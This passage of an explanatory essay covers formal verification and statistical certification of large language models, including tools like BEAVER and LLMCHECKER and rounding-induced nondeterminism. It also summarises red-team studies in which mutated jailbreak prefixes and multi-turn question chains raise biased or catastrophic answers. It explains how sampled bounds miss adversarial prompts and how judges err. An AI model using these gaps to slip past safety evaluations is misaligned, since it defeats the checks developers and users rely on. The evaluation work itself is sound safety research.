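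### Is a proof impossible in principle?

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about large language models, although people who argue that no amount of cleverness or computing power would help often cite it. The theorem applies equally to C programs, and the proof about the A340 was still possible.

Rice's theorem is an even weaker argument against verifying a language model with a limited context, meaning a maximum number of tokens that it can take into account. Suppose that limit is 100,000 tokens, the operator always takes the most likely token, and the software cuts off answers at a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model can receive roughly 10^500,000 different prompts, which is a finite number. A simple program could therefore run the model on every prompt, apply a fixed test to each answer, and report correctly whether any answer fails, although nobody could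 ever carry this out in practice. If the model becomes part of an agent that can store unlimited notes and run programs of its own, Rice's theorem applies to the agent as it does to other software, and proofs about particular cases remain possible.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit on verification that doesn't depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them, while a million random digits usually have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

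Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as a single string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the complexity of x. The main theorem is that, for any sound verifier, once n is large enough, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

To see why, suppose a verifier could prove such a statement with n equal to a trillion. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some x has complexity above a trillion, and print that x. The program needs only a description of the verifier and the number one trillion, which can be written in about 40 bits. It is therefore far shorter than a trillion bits, yet it prints a string that supposedly has no program that short. This is a contradiction, so a sound verifier cannot prove such a statement.

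The argument is valid, but the obstacle comes entirely from the second half of the statement, the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold, and this holds with or without a condition about policy. Proving that a chatbot is safe does not require proving that its answers are complex.

Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, and it is false in general. Suppose a policy requires every answer to end with a full stop. A string of random characters followed by a full stop complies, and a long enough string can exceed any given complexity, yet a verifier can certify it by looking at the last character. A verifier can also certify all compliant cases for any other policy that a program can check in finite time,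 because the record of the check is a proof.

Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This may well be useful, but the claimed limit still applies, because the verifier in the theorem is already a program that checks proofs, and the system can't attach a valid proof to an output if none exists.

None of these arguments shows that a proof about a particular language model is impossible. They do show that no method can be both sound and complete for all programs, and that a sample of an unknown model's answers can't support a sound verdict on it. Trying every prompt is possible in principle but would take far too long. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but that result is about computing time in the worst case, so it doesn't settle how hard one particular model would be to verify.

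Nobody has yet proved a useful property of a large transformer over a meaningful set of prompts, perhaps partly because developers don't build their models to make such proofs possible. Airbus restricts how its engineers write code so that Astrée can analyse it. Similarly, the team behind α,β-CROWN trained one of its two vision transformers partly to have tight interval bounds. Another option is to limit how fast a network's output can change as its input vectors move. Agarwal and colleagues object that such limits multiply from layer to layer into very pessimistic guarantees. The limits also prevent attention from focusing sharply on a single token, which a transformer needs to do to follow exact procedures. According to Agarwal and colleagues, training with these limits has reduced accuracy and produced guarantees too weak to justify the loss. A developer who wanted a verifiable chatbot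 would have to find a restriction that reduces accuracy less, and would still need a written definition of a dangerous answer.

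## Randomness, rounding and proofs about probabilities

A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, but this variation is largely optional and need not prevent proofs about the chatbot. The software's random draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws. If the weights, the seed and every arithmetic operation stay the same, the same prompt always produces the same answer. A verifier could treat the seed as one more input, like a sensor reading.

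In practice, answers often vary even at temperature zero, which by convention means always taking the most likely token.

### The same question a thousand times

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines measured this variation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

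The variation comes from rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 each time and ends with 1000. If it first adds them in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and rounds their sum of 1008 to 1010. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. He's team shuffled eight numbers whose exact sum is zero 10,000 times, added them after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

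A graphics processor has many cores working at once, and in some programs whichever core finishes first adds its part first, so the order of addition can vary. Thinking Machines found that the operations a language model normally uses to generate text avoid this, although many engineers had believed it was why the order varied. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

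The order of the additions can depend on how many other people are sending requests, which a user cannot control. A server handles several requests together in a batch, which is smaller when fewer people are using it. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. If it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards, as with the two pairs above.

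These differences are tiny, but at temperature zero they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. The model then continues from different text, and the answers diverge further.

He's team fixed this by rewriting the operations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. For instance, their attention code always cuts a long sum into pieces of the same length, however busy the server is. After these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code.

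Repeatability makes faults easier to reproduce, and it means the next user will get the same answer that someone has already checked. But it applies only to the same prompt on the same kind of chip with the same software, and it gives no information about any other prompt.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A proof about a neural network that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold when the network runs on rounded numbers.

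Rounding caused a problem for the organisers of the 2025 verification competition when they checked counterexamples. A tool would report an input that violated a property, but the violation sometimes disappeared when the organisers ran the network on that input on their own machine. Kaulen and colleagues explain that rounding can make the same input give different outputs on different hardware, and that they had not noticed this in earlier years.

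Suppose the property is that an output y never exceeds 1. For the same input, one chip might compute 1.0000001 and another 0.9999999, without either being faulty. This input disproves the property on the first chip but not on the second. Anyone who asks whether the network has the property therefore has to specify the arithmetic.

The organisers published two sets of results. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on their machine, and the second also accepted one that came within a millionth of doing so. The looser rule raised the number of incorrect results in the main track from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, the tool that relies on sampling, but NNV's count also rose from 0 to 19 and PyRAT's from 0 to 2. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

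The higher numbers don't necessarily mean the proofs were wrong. Under the looser rule, an input with y = 0.9999999 counts as a counterexample to "y never exceeds 1", so a tool that correctly proved the property would lose points. The stricter rule can instead reject a counterexample that is real on the chip where the tool found it.

A verifier can handle rounding the way it handles an uncertain sensor. In the three-digit example, every order of adding 1000, 4, 4 and 4 gives either 1000 or 1010, so the interval [1000, 1010] covers them all. If an analyser widens its intervals like this at every step, its proofs apply to the rounded program. Alternatively, engineers can prove a property with a margin larger than the rounding error. If y is at most 0.99 in exact arithmetic, it stays below 1 on every chip where rounding changes it by at most 0.001.

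The choice between "Queens" and "New York City" left no such room for rounding error. Even if a proof in exact arithmetic established that the model always writes "Queens" at temperature zero, 8 users in 1,000 would still see the other text. Random sampling is less sensitive to rounding. If rounding changes a token's probability from 0.5001 to 0.4999, the most likely token may change, but a program that samples will still choose this token almost exactly as often. A statement about probabilities can therefore remain true despite rounding that would make a statement about the exact text false.

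### Proving a probability

Engineers have long had methods for proving such statements. Suppose a program sends a message over an unreliable link. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and crashes the program with probability 0.01. Otherwise, the attempt fails harmlessly and the program tries again.

This is a Markov chain. It has a set of states (here "trying", "delivered" and "crashed"), a starting state and, for each state, the probabilities of what comes next. Those probabilities add up to 1 and depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

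A tester might run the program 10,000 times and count the crashes. But the exact answer follows from one equation. Let c be the probability that the program ever crashes. Either the first attempt crashes it, or the attempt fails harmlessly and the program is back where it started:

c = 0.01 + 0.09 × c

The solution is c = 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. It covers every possible run, with any number of attempts, although nobody can predict a particular run.

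Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a notation for questions of this kind. For example, this query asks whether the probability of ever crashing is at most 2 per cent:

```
P<=0.02 (F crashed)
```

F means "at some point in the future", whereas G would mean "at every step". A probabilistic model checker takes a Markov chain and a query, solves the equations, and reports whether the statement is true or what the probability is. In this case, it reports that the statement is true.

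### A language model as a Markov chain

Text generation is also a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far, since the model computes the next token's probabilities from that text alone. The difficulty is the number of states, which reaches 900 million after two steps with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

LLMCHECKER, a tool by Gross and colleagues, keeps only the likely tokens. The user supplies a starting text, the number of tokens to generate, a PCTL query and a small program that turns any text into a whole number, such as a score for how positive it sounds. The user also sets two limits, α and k. At each step, the tool adds tokens, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least α or it has k of them.

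For the earlier example, "So long and thanks for", with α = 0.9 and k = 3, the tool takes "all" (0.44), then "the" (0.33), then "your" (0.15), for a total of 0.92. It creates a state for each of the three longer texts. The remaining 0.08 goes to a single dead-end state that stands for every other continuation. The tool repeats this process for each new text until it reaches the chosen length. It then gives the chain to an existing model checker called Storm, which computes the probability in the query.

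One test calculated the probability that Mistral-7B would lean towards male words at some point in the five tokens after "The player won because". It was 3.65 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for female words. The chain for the male-word query had about 255,000 states and took roughly 13 hours to build and check. Another test looked for copied text using the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita*. The probability that the next five tokens closely matched the original was 33 per cent for Gemma-7B and 6 per cent for the smaller Gemma-2B.

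Gross and colleagues describe these results as exact, which is true only for the reduced chain. They can be very inaccurate for the full model, because nobody knows what the texts in the dead-end states would have contained. The gender test used α = 0.8. If each step covers 80 per cent of the probability, five steps cover 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. The true figure for male words could then be anything from 3.65 per cent to about 70 per cent.

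A result of zero therefore does not prove absence. Two of the models in the gender test scored zero for both male and female words because they had produced no useful text.

As texts get longer, the tool has to examine more of them, and they cover less of the total probability. Suppose the tool keeps three tokens at each step, and these hold 90 per cent of the probability at that step. Ten steps then give 3^10 = 59,049 texts, which leave about 65 per cent of the probability unexamined. A hundred steps give about 5 × 10^47 texts, which hold less than 0.003 per cent of the probability. To cover 90 per cent of the probability for ten-token texts, the tool would have to cover about 99 per cent at every step, which takes many more tokens per step.

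The answer also applies to only one starting text. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with other words, the probability of male words was much higher with "athlete" or "champ" than with "contestant" or "jock".

### Counting what nobody has examined

BEAVER, the tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores a similar tree of texts but accounts for the unexamined part by giving lower and upper limits on the probability that the model's response passes the oracle. The oracle is the fixed procedure that judges finished responses.

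Suppose a user asks for a stranger's email address, the oracle rejects any response that contains one, and responses are at most two tokens long. For simplicity, an address counts as one token. The model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "Try" with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. After "Sorry" it stops with probability 0.9, and after "Try" it gives the address with probability 0.8. BEAVER always continues with the most likely text that it has not yet settled:

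| Step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| Compute the first token's probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Extend "Sorry" and accept the response that stops there (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54) | 0.54 | 1 |
| Extend "Try" and reject the response with the address (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The lower limit is the total probability of the responses that have passed. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed. The gap of 0.22 is the total probability of the texts that BEAVER has not yet shown to pass or fail. The limits are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. In this example, after running the model only three times, the user knows that at least 24 per cent of responses to this prompt reveal the address.

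The user sets a tolerance, and BEAVER stops when no unsettled text has a probability above it. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no tool that builds the tree one text at a time can reach this point with fewer runs of the model. A text cannot be more likely than its beginning, so if an unfinished text is above the tolerance, all its beginnings are too. Any such tool has to extend every unfinished text above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

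The gap between the upper and lower limits on a probability can be much larger than the tolerance, because the probabilities of many unlikely texts can add up. In a test of whether models produce toxic language, the tolerance was 0.001, but the average gap ranged from about 0.22 to 0.39, depending on the model.

Even limits this wide can identify risky prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if more than 10 per cent of the responses fail, and safe otherwise. They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. On the toxicity task, BEAVER classified 279 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and only one as safe, with 20 undecided. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it classified 54 as risky and 142 as safe. The prompts combined requests chosen to provoke toxic text with instructions designed to break the model's safeguards, so these rates don't describe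 ordinary use.

The BEAVER paper compares BEAVER with a verifier that draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this verifier while running the model less than a quarter as often. On insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many and left between 40 and 54 per cent of the prompts undecided.

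BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It needs the model's token probabilities, so an outsider cannot use it on a chatbot that returns only text. Its limits apply to one prompt at a time and only to sampling at temperature 1. The longest responses in the tests had 32 tokens, which is about two sentences. Up to a tenth of the responses to a prompt labelled "safe" may still fail. To prove that fewer than one response in a million fails, BEAVER would have to narrow the gap between its limits to less than a millionth. A method by Nazeri and colleagues (2026), which Wadhwa and colleagues also tested, gives only a lower limit on the probability of harmful text, so it can show that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

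Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which is far too much text for this kind of search. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER only to the answer that followed. When the reasoning contained a draft of the code that passed the security check, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another, risks that a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

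### Merging texts that behave alike

Both tools treat every text as a separate case. Agarwal and colleagues hope to avoid this with a weighted automaton, in which many texts can lead to the same state.

A program might choose at each step between writing "ha" and stopping, each with probability 0.5. A tree representing this program is infinite, because every additional "ha" needs a new state. A weighted automaton needs only one state, with a loop that writes "ha" with weight 0.5 and a final weight of 0.5 for stopping. The probability of a text is the product of the weights along its path, or the sum of these products if several paths produce the same text. The probability of writing at least four "ha"s is 0.5^4, or 1 in 16, with no limit on the text's length.

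To find such an automaton for a transformer, Agarwal and colleagues start with the attention formula, which divides one sum by another. A program can compute both sums by reading the tokens one at a time and keeping running totals. They then build a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. For the "ha" program, every row is half the row above it, so one row determines the whole table and one state is enough. In general, the automaton needs as many states as there are independent rows. If there are too many, a smaller automaton can approximate the table with a limited error.

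This table's exponential size has kept the method from being used on real transformers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table already has about 8 × 10^17 entries.

The theory also covers only a single attention layer. Its first step has a gap because the running totals depend on the last token's query, which a program reading from left to right doesn't know yet. In a one-layer model of this kind, each token in the vocabulary has one fixed query, so the program could keep separate totals for every token. This fix fails in a deeper model, where the query also depends on the preceding text.

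Their paper also includes a test of whether an unknown model's outputs match a given automaton. The test relies on sampled texts, so its result is statistical, and the number of samples it needs also grows exponentially with length.

### How much of the difficulty is due to randomness?

For a single prompt, randomness explains much of the difficulty. At temperature zero, with repeatable arithmetic, a developer can generate one answer and check it with the oracle, and the result for that prompt will not change. With random sampling, the developer has to consider a tree of possible answers. In the toxicity test, BEAVER ran the model about 450 to 600 times per prompt on average for four of the five models, whereas a single answer of 32 tokens takes at most 32 runs. Randomness therefore required 14 to 19 times as many runs and still left a wide gap between the probability bounds. Both problems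 get worse as answers get longer.

But switching off the random draws does little to help a developer who wants a guarantee for every prompt. There are still far too many prompts to try, and a deterministic model can fail on any of them. Some proofs about the collision-avoidance networks took days, even though those networks involve no random draws.

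## What testing and statistics can guarantee

Aviation regulators want each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Rushby explains this number with an example in which an airliner type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 failure conditions. To have at most about one such failure in the fleet's lifetime, engineers must keep each condition to about one occurrence in a billion hours. Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but regulators have kept the number.

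The target applies to failures of aircraft systems. For the software inside them, authorities ask for a design assurance level rather than evidence of a failure rate, because nobody can measure a rate that low.

### Why nobody can measure one in a billion

A pump maker can estimate from records how often pumps wear out and fail. Software doesn't wear out. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification.

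A failure rate is meaningful even for a program that makes no random choices, because an incorrect program fails unpredictably. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that nobody knows which inputs will come next or which untried inputs would trigger a fault.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure such a rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini, who also concluded in 1993 that testing cannot confirm reliability this high. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,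 Littlewood describes the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

How, then, can evidence of correctness support a claim about failure rates? Rushby describes an answer that Littlewood and Strigini helped to develop. Call software perfect if it never causes a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely on reviews, tests and proofs to make imperfection unlikely. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and use random testing to limit the probability that it fails. Rushby doubts that level A achieves a failure probability of one in a billion. He suggests that heavy testing may bring the probability that imperfect software fails below one in a thousand, and that DO-178B may bring the probability of imperfection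 down only to about one in 10,000.

Nobody claims that a large language model is perfect in this sense, so its developer, like the nuclear industry, has to rely on testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

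(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore claim a failure rate below about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 trials, below about 0.1 per cent. If each flight hour counts as a trial, the tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to meet the aviation target.

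The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate is above 3/n, the tester has less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures and therefore reporting a limit that is too low.

Small samples give only weak upper limits on the failure rate, even when no failures occur. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports tests of when a small Google model should decline to answer. One test had no failures in 41 cases and another had none in 22, which gave upper limits of 7 and 13 per cent.

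Chatbot developers can run trials faster than aircraft makers can. Butler and Finelli found that about 16 months of testing could show that a system meets even the aviation target, if the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. This doesn't help aircraft makers, because flight control software receives ten or more inputs per second. But a chatbot company can run three million prompts on many machines at once, and if none caused a failure, the result would support a failure rate of at most one in a million. The company would still have to choose suitable prompts and judge three million answers.

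### Certifying a language model by sampling

A sampled certificate starts with a distribution of prompts, which is a procedure for drawing prompts at random. In a medical example from *Lumos* (2025), a program picks a random drug from a database, then a disease that the drug treats and another for which doctors should not prescribe it. The model must choose the drug that fits this description from four options in random order. The certificate uses 1,000 such questions.

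The tester draws prompts independently and judges each of the model's answers as a pass or a failure. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, then uses the number of failures to calculate an interval for the model's failure rate. For a 95 per cent interval, the upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing the observed number or more.

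One failure in 50 trials gives a two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate of 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. Three failures in 10,000 trials give an interval of about 0.006 to 0.088 per cent. A two-sided interval divides the remaining 5 per cent between its two ends, so n trials with no failures give an upper limit of about 3.7/n, instead of the one-sided limit of 3/n. For 50 trials, the two-sided upper limit is 7.1 per cent.

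Unlike BEAVER's exact limits, a sampled certificate can cover an enormous set of prompts and needs only the model's answers, but it has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

Sampling can also be used to estimate how likely a single prompt is to produce a harmful answer, but it is less informative when such answers are rare. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to the same prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7, so the lower limit on the probability of harm was an uninformative zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped.

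### Certificates for bias

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way. In each trial, the model received prompts that differed only in a demographic group, such as one about a man and one about a woman in the same profession. A bias detector program compared the answers, and the trial failed if the detector found bias.

The researchers tested for gender bias with 250 unfinished sentences about professions and for racial bias with 48 stereotypes. In each trial, they put a random prefix in front of the prompts. One type of prefix was a string of random tokens. Another was a well-known jailbreak, which is a text written to get around a model's safeguards, with instructions from other jailbreaks mixed in and some tokens replaced at random. A third type added noise to the jailbreak's vectors, which is possible only with open models.

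Each certificate used 50 trials and 95 per cent confidence. These are the average results for the sentences about professions, as percentages of unbiased responses:

| Model | No prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6 | 93–100 | 92–100 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 92–100 | 80–96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 92–100 | 60–83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 92–100 | 44–67 |
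| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 |

Fifty unbiased results out of 50 give an interval of 93 to 100 per cent, so Claude's results are about as good as this test allows. They are still consistent with bias in up to about one response in 14. Gemini ran with its safety filters switched off. At 95 per cent confidence, about a dozen of the 250 certificates for each model and prefix type could be wrong by chance.

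The results for GPT-4 show why random variation is useful. With the original jailbreak, 99.9 per cent of its responses were unbiased. A tester who tried only the original would have found almost no bias, but altered versions often produced it.

### Certificates for harmful conversations

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the method to conversations. They took 68 scenarios about cybercrime or about chemical and biological harm, each with a harmful question that a malicious user might want answered. For each scenario, they had language models write less harmful questions about related people or books, and kept 100. They linked questions with similar but not nearly identical meanings, so that a program could create plausible conversations by following the links at random.

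The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and each way of choosing questions, and GPT-4o judged whether any answer was catastrophic. In the version below, the last question had to be close in meaning to the harmful one. The table gives the median limits on the percentage of conversations with a catastrophic answer:

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5 | 0.1–10.6 |
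| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5–24.3 | 30.9–59.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5–45.7 | 43.2–71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9–50.8 | 54.3–81.3 |
| Mistral Large | 43.2–71.8 | 53.3–80.5 |

These certificates are better at showing danger than safety. With randomly chosen questions and occasional jailbreaks, the median lower limit for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime was 72 per cent, which is strong evidence of a problem. But with only 50 trials, the upper limit could not fall below 7.1 per cent for any model.

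Asking questions one at a time missed much of the risk. In 157 of the 160 cybercrime tests of DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower limit on the failure rate was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions. The models often refused a harmful question on its own but answered it after other questions, even unrelated ones.

Still, the percentages apply only to conversations that the program generates. It chooses among the permitted questions with equal probability, which real users don't do.

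### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It adjusts a model's output until the error rate is acceptable, for example by giving several possible answers, rather than measuring how often the model's answer is wrong.

Suppose a model ranks possible answers to a question from most to least likely. A developer takes 99 questions with known answers, records each correct answer's position in the model's list, and sorts the 99 positions from smallest to largest. If the 90th value is 4, the system will show the top four answers to every new question.

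The correct answer to the new question also has a position. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its position is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 90, so the four answers include the correct one with a probability of at least 90 per cent. This guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, although a bad model needs a longer list.

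*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) assumes that old and new questions are independent draws from the same distribution. Its basic guarantee depends on this assumption. The guarantee is that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer with the chosen probability, averaged over the sets of old questions the developer might have used. An unlucky set can give a lower rate. The average can also hide differences between users. If 90 per cent of questions are easy and the system always succeeds on them, it meets a 90 per cent target even if it fails on every hard question.

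A related method, conformal risk control, can keep the error rate below a limit by letting the system decline some questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested it on 716 configurations. At strict limits, the best variant certified only 80. Models that produced data in JSON, a fixed format, made almost no errors and were certified without declining anything. The method cannot make an unreliable model reliable, and it correctly certified nothing on open-ended factual questions, where the average risk was 80 per cent, even with a limit of 20 per cent.

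### Users who search for failures

A bound computed from sampled prompts assumes that users draw their prompts from the same distribution as the tester, but someone who wants the model to fail looks for prompts that make it fail.

Even random prompts can cause a failure if there are enough of them. If one prompt in a thousand fails, a user who draws 3,000 at random has a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, which is the rule of three in reverse. For a single prompt repeated k times, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calculates the chance of at least one harmful answer as 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance on each attempt. Its experiments suggest that testing only at temperature zero underestimates this risk, especially for more capable models.

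An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer attempts. The bound can also hold when some prompt always produces a dangerous answer, as long as the tester's distribution rarely includes that prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe their certificates as covering average behaviour, not the worst case. A tester can include known jailbreaks in the distribution, but an attacker can then look for one the tester left out.

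### Changed usage

The distribution of inputs can also change without any bad intent, as when a company tests a chatbot on billing questions and customers start asking about medicines. Engineers can often extend a test result for a mechanical system to similar conditions. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this is usually impossible for software, where a small change in the input can completely change the result.

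*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect. Five models answered only when their stated confidence was above a threshold chosen on one set of questions, ARC, to keep the error rate at or below 20 per cent. With the same thresholds on another set, TruthfulQA, all five exceeded that limit. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded it by only 1.3 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on about half of the questions it answered.

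Researchers wrote the questions in both sets as tests, so the sets may differ less from each other than a test does from everyday use. A company can regularly sample real conversations and recalculate its bound, but each new bound applies only to the period it sampled.

### Mistaken judges

People can't read millions of answers, so testers use other programs to judge them. The certificate puts an upper bound on how often the judging program flags a failure, which may differ from how often the model fails. The bias detector for the profession sentences matched human judgments in only 76 per cent of cases.

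A judge that misses half of all failures makes the model's failure rate look half as high as it is. If the judge misses every failure in a particular language, no number of trials in that language will reveal the problem. False alarms make the model look less safe than it is. If a judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good answers, even a perfect model will seem to fail about 30 times in 3,000 trials.

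Testers can estimate the judge's error rate by comparing its verdicts with people's on a random sample. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that declines uncertain cases, with a Clopper-Pearson limit on its error rate for the rest. The model's true failure rate is at most the rate at which the judge reports failures plus the rate at which the judge is wrong. If a judge decides every case, reports failures less than 0.1 per cent of the time and is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, the tester can claim only that the model fails less than 1.1 per cent of the time. Testing the model on more prompts won't lower that limit much, because most of it comes from the judge's error rate. To show by the same method that a judge's error rate is below one in a million, people would have to check about three million of its verdicts and find no mistakes.

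### Model updates

Running 3,000 trials without a failure provides evidence about the version tested. If the developer changes the weights, the count restarts at zero. Changing the temperature can matter too. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, found harmful answers that appeared only at the higher setting.

Software engineers have tried to carry evidence over from earlier versions of a program with reliability growth models, which extend the trend in failure rates across successive repairs. Butler and Finelli applied one to six programs. In the first, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. But to reach the aviation target, testers would have to keep finding increasingly rare faults. For the six programs, finding just the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

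These calculations generously assume that the trend continues. This is doubtful for a language model, because retraining to fix one behaviour can make another worse.

Repeated testing also makes a wrong bound more likely. If a developer tests 20 versions and each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 64 per cent. The developer may then release a version that looked best only by luck. A standard correction divides the 5 per cent by 20, which raises the rule of three's bound from 3/n to roughly 6/n. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this correction to certify how many attacks a filter misses.

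### When is one in a thousand enough?

Rushby says that the nuclear industry typically uses random testing to show that protection software fails less than once in a thousand demands. This is useful because the software has to act only when something else has gone wrong. If that happened once every ten years, a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean about one unprotected emergency every 10,000 years.

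The same bound can be enough for a language model that sorts customer emails, if staff can easily correct a message that goes to the wrong department. It can also help a company choose between two models, if the company tests both on its own emails.

A company can multiply a chatbot's failure rate by its filter's miss rate only if the miss rate holds for the harmful answers that this chatbot gives. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer at most once in a thousand requests, and the filter misses at most one in a thousand of those answers, harmful answers reach users at most once in a million requests. But a prompt that fools the chatbot may also fool the filter. Butler and Finelli described a similar problem with running several independently written programs side by side. Engineers cannot assume that the programs fail independently, and testing that assumption at very low failure rates is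 as impractical as testing the whole system.

If a service gives a billion answers a day, a failure rate bound of one in a thousand allows up to a million failures a day. That may be tolerable for clumsy wording, but not for instructions that could help someone kill. The bound is also far too weak for flight control. A program that receives ten inputs per second and fails on one in a thousand fails about every 100 seconds. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at the same input rate, a program would need to fail on fewer than about three in a million billion inputs to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

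## Enforcing rules on outputs and actions

Testing gives bounds on the failure rate that are too weak when a single failure could kill someone, and nobody can prove much about a large model itself. A developer can sometimes avoid both problems by putting a simpler program between the model and the outside world. If that program blocks every output or action that would break a rule, the rule holds whatever the model does, and engineers need to verify only the simpler program.

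A filter for forbidden phrases already works this way, but the rule it enforces is of little use. More useful rules exist for data formats, aircraft and some of the actions AI systems take.

### Blocking illegal tokens

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' emails, and another program reads the result. That program accepts only records of this form:

```
{"team": "repairs", "urgent": true}
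```

The team must be "billing" or "repairs", and "urgent" must be true or false. A language model will usually follow these instructions, but it may start with "Sure, here is the record" or output a third team name.

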